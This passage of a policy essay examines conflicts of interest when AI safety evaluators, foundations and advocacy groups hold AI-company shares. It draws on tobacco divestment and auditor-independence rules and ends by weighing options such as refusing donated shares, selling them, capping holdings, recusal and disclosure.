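Suppose the market returns 5 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 16%. Suppose also that AI stock makes up a fifth of the market, with a standard deviation of 25% and a correlation of 0.7 with other shares. If investors with 1% of all invested money refused to own AI stock, the cost of capital for AI companies would rise by about 0.013 percentage points. Safety organizations and their funders have far less than 1% of the world's investments.

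A much larger boycott might matter more for AI than it has for tobacco. Evans and colleagues report that by August 2024, 210 financial institutions managing over $18 trillion had signed a pledge not to invest in tobacco. That is roughly 16% of the world's professionally managed money. If the same fraction of investors refused to own AI stock, the increase in the model would be 0.23 points. For an industry that is 1% of the market, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the increase would be about 0.01 points, because other investors can easily absorb the shares.

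*Buying as a mission hedge*

The effect in the model reverses when a charity buys extra AI stock. If mission hedgers moved $10 billion into AI stock in a world market worth $80 trillion, the cost of capital for AI companies would fall by about 0.0008 percentage points. For a company raising $81 billion, as Anthropic did in its IPO, investors would require about $630,000 a year less in expected returns. That benefits the company, but the charities would have $1 million more for safety work if their $10 billion of AI stock rose by just 0.01%.

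If selling listed shares has little effect on a company's finances, buying them does little harm. Someone who dismisses divestment for this reason can't consistently object that a mission hedge speeds up AI. The calculation doesn't cover a start-up's early funding rounds.

### Whether stigma works where price doesn't

Supporters of divestment often say they want to damage an industry's reputation, which could make it easier to pass laws against it. Philip Morris seems to have worried about this. Hopkins' $5.3 million in tobacco stock was trivial to the company, yet it sent executives to argue against the sale. Nathaniel Wander, one of the researchers who studied the company's documents, thought it wanted to avoid public rejection by medical schools.

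There is also some evidence that stigma leads other investors to sell. *Institutional investment in addictive industries* found that investors that had signed the tobacco pledge most often justified excluding an industry by pointing to international standards and the risk to their reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pension Fund to Sell Portion of Tobacco Holdings* (1996) reported that a large New York teachers' pension fund voted to sell $90 million of tobacco stock two days after the AMA urged investors to drop mutual funds that owned it. But the fund kept three-quarters of its tobacco shares, and tobacco companies were facing lawsuits that gave any investor a reason to sell.

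It's much harder to show that divestment led to stricter laws. The number of countries with at least one strong anti-tobacco policy rose from 44 in 2007 to 151 in 2023, and smoking became less common. Medical evidence, lawsuits and decades of campaigning could explain both changes without divestment. The stigma around tobacco probably made divestment more common, but there's little evidence that divestment added much to that stigma.

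If stigma does work, though, mission hedging has a drawback that isn't in the model. A well-known safety organization that publicly bought AI stock might make the industry look more respectable. Explaining the purchase publicly, as Roth Tran suggested, would draw more attention to it. The effect is likely to be small for an obscure fund and larger for an organization that governments consult.

### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

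*Tobacco companies weren't helping to cure lung cancer*

AI developers do safety research, and evaluators can't test an unreleased model without a developer's permission. Tobacco companies had much less to offer health charities, though they also presented themselves as part of the solution. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* describes how Philip Morris set up a department in the late 1990s to discourage young people from smoking, with a budget of $100 million a year. The company was facing lawsuits and falling public support at the time.

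An AI developer has more power over evaluators than Philip Morris had over Hopkins, because evaluators need the developer to give them access. In this respect, the difference from tobacco strengthens the case for selling, because under Anthropic's policy an evaluator that owns shares in the company can't review its safety claims.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation may be a closer comparison than the universities. It has done a great deal to help people stop smoking, and in 2011 its endowment was mainly in Johnson & Johnson stock. Johnson & Johnson makes products that help people quit, so the foundation's work served both its mission and its finances, but it also had a financial reason to prefer treatments that used those products. A funder with Anthropic shares might likewise prefer safety research that makes Anthropic's models more useful to customers.

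*Tobacco's harm was already known*

When Harvard sold its shares, the US health secretary was blaming smoking for about 300,000 deaths a year. The worst harms people fear from AI haven't happened and may never happen. Bok also thought cigarettes had almost no redeeming benefit, which few people would say about AI. These differences make it harder to argue that profiting from AI stock is plainly wrong.

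Some universities weren't convinced they should sell even tobacco stock. In 2014 the University of Pennsylvania asked whether making and selling tobacco was a moral evil comparable to genocide or apartheid, or a health problem better addressed in other ways, and it kept its shares. A board that applied such a high standard to AI would be very unlikely to sell its AI-company shares.

But uncertainty about the harm makes conflicts of interest more serious. By 1981 nobody needed the AMA's opinion to know that smoking was dangerous, so its tobacco shares were mostly an embarrassment. Governments and the public rely on evaluators to find out how dangerous a new AI model is. If AI stock biased an evaluator's judgment, there might be no large body of independent evidence to correct the mistake.

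*Much AI stock arrives as a gift*

The universities had bought their tobacco shares, while many safety organizations may receive Anthropic shares they never chose to own. The Gates Foundation had a similar problem in May 2007. Warren Buffett had given it stock in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, which invested in PetroChina. PetroChina's state-owned parent drilled for oil in Sudan, whose government was waging war in Darfur. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Under Fire for Owning Berkshire Stock* (2007) reported that the gift brought the foundation more criticism.

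Buffett was also a trustee of the foundation, but a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that he had no part in its investment decisions, including any about the Berkshire shares. Even when a donor has no part in these decisions, a charity may hesitate to sell donated shares if it hopes the donor will give again. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think a donation often ties a university to the donor more closely than an investment ties it to a company.

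A charity can be excused for owning donated shares that it isn't yet allowed to sell. Once an Anthropic lock-up ends, a charity that keeps its shares is choosing to do so, just as Harvard chose to keep its tobacco stock until 1989.

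## Rules for institutions that own part of what they study

American medical research has detailed rules for a scientist who owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing, but very few binding rules for a university that owns the same shares.

The main federal rule on financial conflicts of interest comes from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, and covers research the service funds. A university that takes this money must collect its researchers' financial disclosures, decide which interests could bias their work, and manage those conflicts. The rule doesn't restrict the university's own investments, so a university could make a professor sell $10,000 of a drug company's shares while its endowment kept $10 million of them. In 2009 the government asked whether the rule should also cover institutions' own financial interests, but the version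 it adopted in 2011 left them out.

### How one university handles a researcher's shares

MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to disclose any stake in an unlisted company. They must disclose shares in a listed company if the shares are worth more than $100,000 and the business seems related to their work. The threshold drops to $5,000 if the company funds any of their research. A spouse's, partner's or dependent child's shares can count too.

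Suppose an MIT professor who studies AI safety owns $50,000 of Anthropic stock. Before the company's listing in November 2026, she had to disclose it. Now she doesn't have to unless Anthropic funds her research or she has a Public Health Service (PHS) grant, which has a lower disclosure threshold. Stricter rules for unlisted companies make sense for a start-up whose value may depend on one professor's results. But Anthropic was already worth $965 billion before it listed, so her conflict of interest was about the same before and after the listing.

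An MIT official decides whether a disclosed interest is related to the researcher's work. If it is, a committee considers whether the interest could bias the research and advises the vice president for research, who makes the final decision. The researcher can remove the conflict by selling the shares or dropping the project. Otherwise she needs a written plan for managing the conflict, and she can't begin the research until her department head, the committee and the vice president all approve it.

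MIT also bans some combinations outright. For example, a researcher can't accept research money from an unlisted company in which she has a significant interest, or run a study on people that could affect such a company's finances.

MIT's review of a professor's shares works because the reviewers don't own the shares. If MIT's endowment owned them, everyone involved in the review would work for the owner. MIT's definition of a significant financial interest covers only researchers and their families, so the review excludes the endowment's holdings.

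### Attempts to cover the institution

A task force of the Association of American Universities warned in 2001 that financial conflicts strike "to the heart of the integrity of the institution". It advised universities to always disclose their conflicts, manage them in most cases, and ban the conflicted activity when necessary. *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that federal health officials were advised around the same time to write guidance or regulations on institutional conflicts.

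The AAU and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) went further in February 2008 with *Protecting Patients, Preserving Integrity, Advancing Health*. The report covers a university's shares, royalties and large gifts from companies, and the investments of its senior officials. If one of these could affect a study on patients, the report advises the university not to run the study unless it has compelling reasons. It also advises universities to keep the people who manage investments separate from those who oversee research.

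Medical News Today's *Conflict Of Interest Policies In U.S. Medical Schools Show Disparity* describes a 2008 survey of U.S. medical schools led by Susan Ehringhaus of the AAMC. Only 38% of the schools that answered had a policy on the institution's own financial interests, while at least two-thirds had one for their officials. It's easier to ask a dean to sell shares than a university to give up an investment that funds its work.

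The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* in 2009. The report recommended that an institution's board set up a committee to oversee the institution's own conflicts of interest. No member should have a relevant conflict, and at least one should come from outside the institution. The committee would report to the full board every year, and the institution would publish that report with confidential details removed. The Institute also wanted the National Institutes of Health to require universities to report their institutional conflicts and what they had done about them. The 2011 federal rule didn't include this requirement, so American universities still follow the advice mostly by choice.

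### Why auditors can take fees but not shares

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, bars accounting firms from investing directly in the companies they audit, though a firm can earn millions of dollars from such a company. The ban extends to the people who work on the audit, their managers, many of the firm's other partners, and their close families. The SEC also forbids fees that depend on what the audit finds.

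An auditor paid a fixed fee receives the same amount whether the accounts are good or bad, whereas one who owns shares in the company makes money by approving the accounts. A fixed fee can still encourage leniency, since an auditor who is too strict may not be hired again the next year.

The SEC rule also covers shares that an auditor receives from a client as an unsolicited gift or inheritance. The auditor can remain independent by selling them as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after knowing about them and having the right to sell. A safety organization could copy this rule, but if its Anthropic shares were under a lock-up, the 30 days might not begin for months.

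Even a strict ban needs enforcement. In January 2000 the SEC published an investigation that found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, many of them investments in audit clients. Almost half of the firm's partners had reported committing at least one violation.

### What AI evaluators require of themselves

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the SEC rule, and each writes its own policy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have less power than the developers. More evaluators will soon need a clear definition of independence. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent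 audits starting in January 2028.

Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether models deceive people, follows a policy similar to an accounting firm's. It generally asks developers to pay a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and other grants or investments from organizations Apollo evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer has to stay out of that developer's evaluation. The published rules don't cover shares that Apollo itself might own or gifts from a developer's employees.

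METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and now refuses all donations from AI company employees. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Its public summary sets no specific limit on staff members' shares and leaves the details to a longer policy. METR's 2024 profile *Holden Karnofsky* states that Karnofsky had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

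Apollo's fees from developers give it income that doesn't depend on donors, but only as long as developers keep hiring it. METR doesn't need those fees, but it relies more on donors, some of whom own AI stock. Neither organization's policy covers all the ways AI money can reach an evaluator.

*The developers' conditions*

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic now bars its embedded evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic seems to interpret dependence narrowly, though. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't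 have other significant business with the developers they assess.

A ban on shares also leaves the developer free to choose its own evaluator, which experts described as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

*Government institutes*

Government testers have stricter personal rules. Staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are federal employees, so the criminal law on government employees' financial interests applies to them. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, who must declare shares they could benefit from through their official position and follow any instructions to keep or sell them.

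Like the rules for medical researchers, the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees cover the individual's investments but not the institution's. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A federal employee might have to sell Intel shares before working on a policy that affects the company, but that rule doesn't require the government to sell its stake.

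*Funders and journalists*

Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to list financial interests and relationships that could affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. This disclosure could reveal, for example, if a grantmaker's husband owns Anthropic shares. It wouldn't address the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to a nonprofit.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, proposed relying mainly on disclosure in *Request for Feedback*, a draft of its conflict policy. It thought that only a few conflicts, such as a romantic relationship with an applicant, should stop a grant or completely exclude a fund member from the decision. In a small field, a rule that excluded everyone who knew an applicant might leave nobody qualified to judge the application.

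The publication Transformer may have the strictest personal investment rule among these organizations. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover, betting on those shares, or owning AI-related funds, but allows broad index funds. An evaluator could adopt the same rule without much burden on most of its employees, but it would be harder on those who have just left an AI developer with shares they can't yet sell.

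### Comparing the tools

The hypothetical evaluator holds $4 million of its $10 million reserve in donated shares of one developer. Its possible responses to the gift differ greatly in how much it would still lose if one of its reports lowered the developer's share price by 10%.

| Response | Shares it still owns | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the gift | $0 | $0 |
| Sell on receipt | $0 after the sale | $0 |
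| Cap the stake at 5% of the reserve | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Move the shares to a trust for its benefit | $4 million until the trustee sells | $400,000 |
| Recuse staff who own shares personally | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Disclose the stake | $4 million | $400,000 |

Refusal is the only response that prevents the evaluator from ever owning the shares. It costs $4 million in this example. If the donor sells the shares and gives the cash instead, the evaluator has no stake in the price, but the donor may still have influence because the evaluator may want another gift next year. A refusal policy can also be too narrow. METR's rule refers to donations from employees, so as worded it may not cover someone who has left Anthropic but kept $10 million of its stock.

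**Selling donated shares on receipt** lets an evaluator keep the money without keeping a stake in the developer, unless a lock-up or insider-trading law prevents the sale. The evaluator could give a broker written instructions to sell the shares before it has any confidential information about the developer's models. But an evaluator whose staff work inside the developer may never be without such information, so it would do better to ask the donor to sell the shares first and donate the proceeds.

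A cap on AI-company shares limits the damage from any one company and still lets the organization keep a small holding for diversification. It has to cover the whole AI sector as well as each company, because a 5% limit per company would still let an organization put half its reserve into ten AI companies. The board must also decide what happens when prices rise. If a $500,000 stake triples while the rest of the reserve stays at $9.5 million, it becomes nearly 14% of the total, and a board that had hoped for such a gain will be tempted to raise the limit.

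Holding the shares in a separate legal entity can keep investment managers from pressing evaluators to protect the shares, and evaluators from passing confidential information to the managers. It does little to reduce the evaluator's incentive to favor the companies if the evaluator still receives all the profits. The same people may also control both entities. The Gates Foundation moved its endowment into a separate trust in 2006, but Bill and Melinda Gates were the trustees, and the move didn't prevent newspaper criticism of its investments a few months later.

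A blind trust adds secrecy, because an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. But an evaluator still knows which shares it put in. US ethics law therefore treats an official who puts shares into a blind trust as having a conflict over them until the trustee reports having sold them or they are worth less than $1,000. If a contract prevented the trustee from selling Anthropic shares, the evaluator would know it still owned them.

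**Recusal** works well for an individual. If one METR researcher owns Anthropic stock, a colleague can do the Anthropic review. But if METR itself owns the stock, everyone who could take over has the same employer, so the whole organization would have to recuse itself and let another evaluator do the work, and there may not be many. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers had cited in 75 reports on their models, and 68% were the developers' own. The same outside evaluators kept reappearing, with funding from a small group of sources, so a replacement could easily have the same funder.

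**Disclosure** reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. It helps outsiders decide whether to seek a second opinion, and it may discourage a board from buying shares it would be embarrassed to announce. But it can also make the advice worse, as in the coin-jar experiment, or be too vague to help. A statement that an endowment "may include technology companies" could describe one that holds an index fund or one that holds $50 million of Anthropic shares.

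### Moving the shares from a donor to a foundation

When Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, they gave up the personal profit. If a $500 million stake then doubled, the nonprofit would have the extra $500 million, which the couple could otherwise have spent on anything. US law strictly limits how a charity can benefit its founders.

Donating the shares to a nonprofit matters if the worry is that donors will shape AI policy to enrich themselves. But the nonprofit then has a reason to want the shares to rise, since the gain pays for its grants, and the donors may still care about the gain if they help decide where the grants go. The transfer also changes less for donors who had always planned to give the shares away, because they had little personal profit at stake.

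Transferring shares from a donor to a foundation can strengthen the institutional conflict in one respect. A donor might spend the profits on a house or a political campaign, but a foundation has to use them for charity. If the foundation funds mainly AI safety, its grantees' future budgets depend more directly on Anthropic's share price. That link would end only if the donor or the foundation sold the shares.

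### An evaluator, a foundation and an advocacy group

Evaluators have the strongest reason to follow the auditors' rule and own no shares in the developers they test. They should refuse gifts of those shares or ask donors to send cash instead.

An evaluator's staff rules need more flexibility. Many of the people best at evaluation have worked for AI developers, and an organization that turned away everyone with leftover equity would lose people who know how these companies work. Apollo's recusal rule lets it hire them and keep them away from evaluations of their former employer. Recusal is harder for senior staff. A director who can't take part in any decision about Anthropic can't really lead an evaluator that spends half its time on Anthropic, so the board should require the director to sell their Anthropic shares.

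A grantmaking foundation may already have billions of dollars in AI stock, and refusing the shares would mean giving up much of the money for its grants. It could set and publish a cap on its stake and a schedule for selling down to that cap once the lock-up ends. If it kept a larger stake as a mission hedge, it would need stronger protection for grants to organizations that judge the company.

For example, a foundation could give $30 million to an independent panel to choose evaluators for the next three years. The foundation couldn't take the money back after a harsh report about a company it partly owned. It would still choose the panel and decide whether to renew it, so it shouldn't fill the panel with its friends. The foundation should also name its AI holdings and give their approximate size, because grantees learn nothing useful from the label "private investments". A committee like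 the one the Institute of Medicine proposed could check that staff followed these rules.

*The advocacy group* has a conflict of interest involving the whole AI industry, so the natural choice is to ban holdings in any AI company and in funds that concentrate on AI. Recusal is almost useless because nearly everything the group does could affect AI stock prices.

An advocacy group has less need to appear impartial than an evaluator does, because its position is public and people can check its arguments without seeing secret test results. But it would look much more hypocritical if it profited from companies it wanted to stop. The main risk is that it would weaken its demands to protect its investments, which outsiders would struggle to detect because groups also compromise for legitimate reasons.

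A group that campaigns for a rule affecting one developer more than others needs to be especially careful. At a minimum, it should disclose any stake in a company that would benefit from the rule, but it would have much less to explain if it sold the stake before the campaign began.

### Should an evaluator look at what its funders own?

An evaluator that owns no shares can still lose money when its funder's shares fall. Suppose it spends $20 million a year and gets $8 million of that from a foundation with half of its assets in Anthropic. A critical report lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%, so the foundation's assets fall by 5%. If the foundation cuts its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses $400,000 a year. An evaluator with $4 million of Anthropic shares would lose the same amount, but only once.

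If the foundation had only 4% of its assets in Anthropic, the same report would cost the evaluator $32,000 a year. An evaluator can estimate its indirect exposure by multiplying the funder's share of its budget by the developer's share of the funder's assets. The result is 1.6% in this case and 20% in the earlier one. An exposure of 20% is large enough to deserve the same attention as a direct stake, while 1.6% could reasonably go unmentioned.

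The calculation leaves out a funder's power to punish. A foundation with $5 billion of Anthropic stock would lose $500 million if the price fell by 10%, far more than it gives any evaluator. It would have a strong financial incentive to avoid funding harsh critics, even if it never acted on that incentive. The incentive depends on the size of the foundation's stake in dollars, so looking only at percentages could miss a problem at a very large, diversified foundation.

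An institution cannot trace every indirect holding of AI stock among its funders. The many donors to a pooled fund, for instance, may own such stock through pension plans, companies or trusts. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* could map only the funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed. A workable rule would be to ask about the assets of any funder that supplies at least 10% of the budget, and to trace a grant back one more step if an intermediary merely passes the money on.

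The current rules focus on where donors work. This is easy to check, but METR must refuse a gift from a junior Anthropic employee with $20,000 of stock, while it can still accept money from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Rules that also covered ownership would be more consistent but harder to enforce, because private investors don't have to disclose their holdings.

An evaluator that discovers a large indirect stake can still accept the grant. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and financially fragile. Losing 40% of its budget could make an evaluator more dependent on its remaining funders. The evaluator could instead disclose the funder's stake, look for other funders, and ask for several years of money in advance. A funder that has already paid a grant in full can't reduce it because its shares have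 fallen or because it disliked a report.
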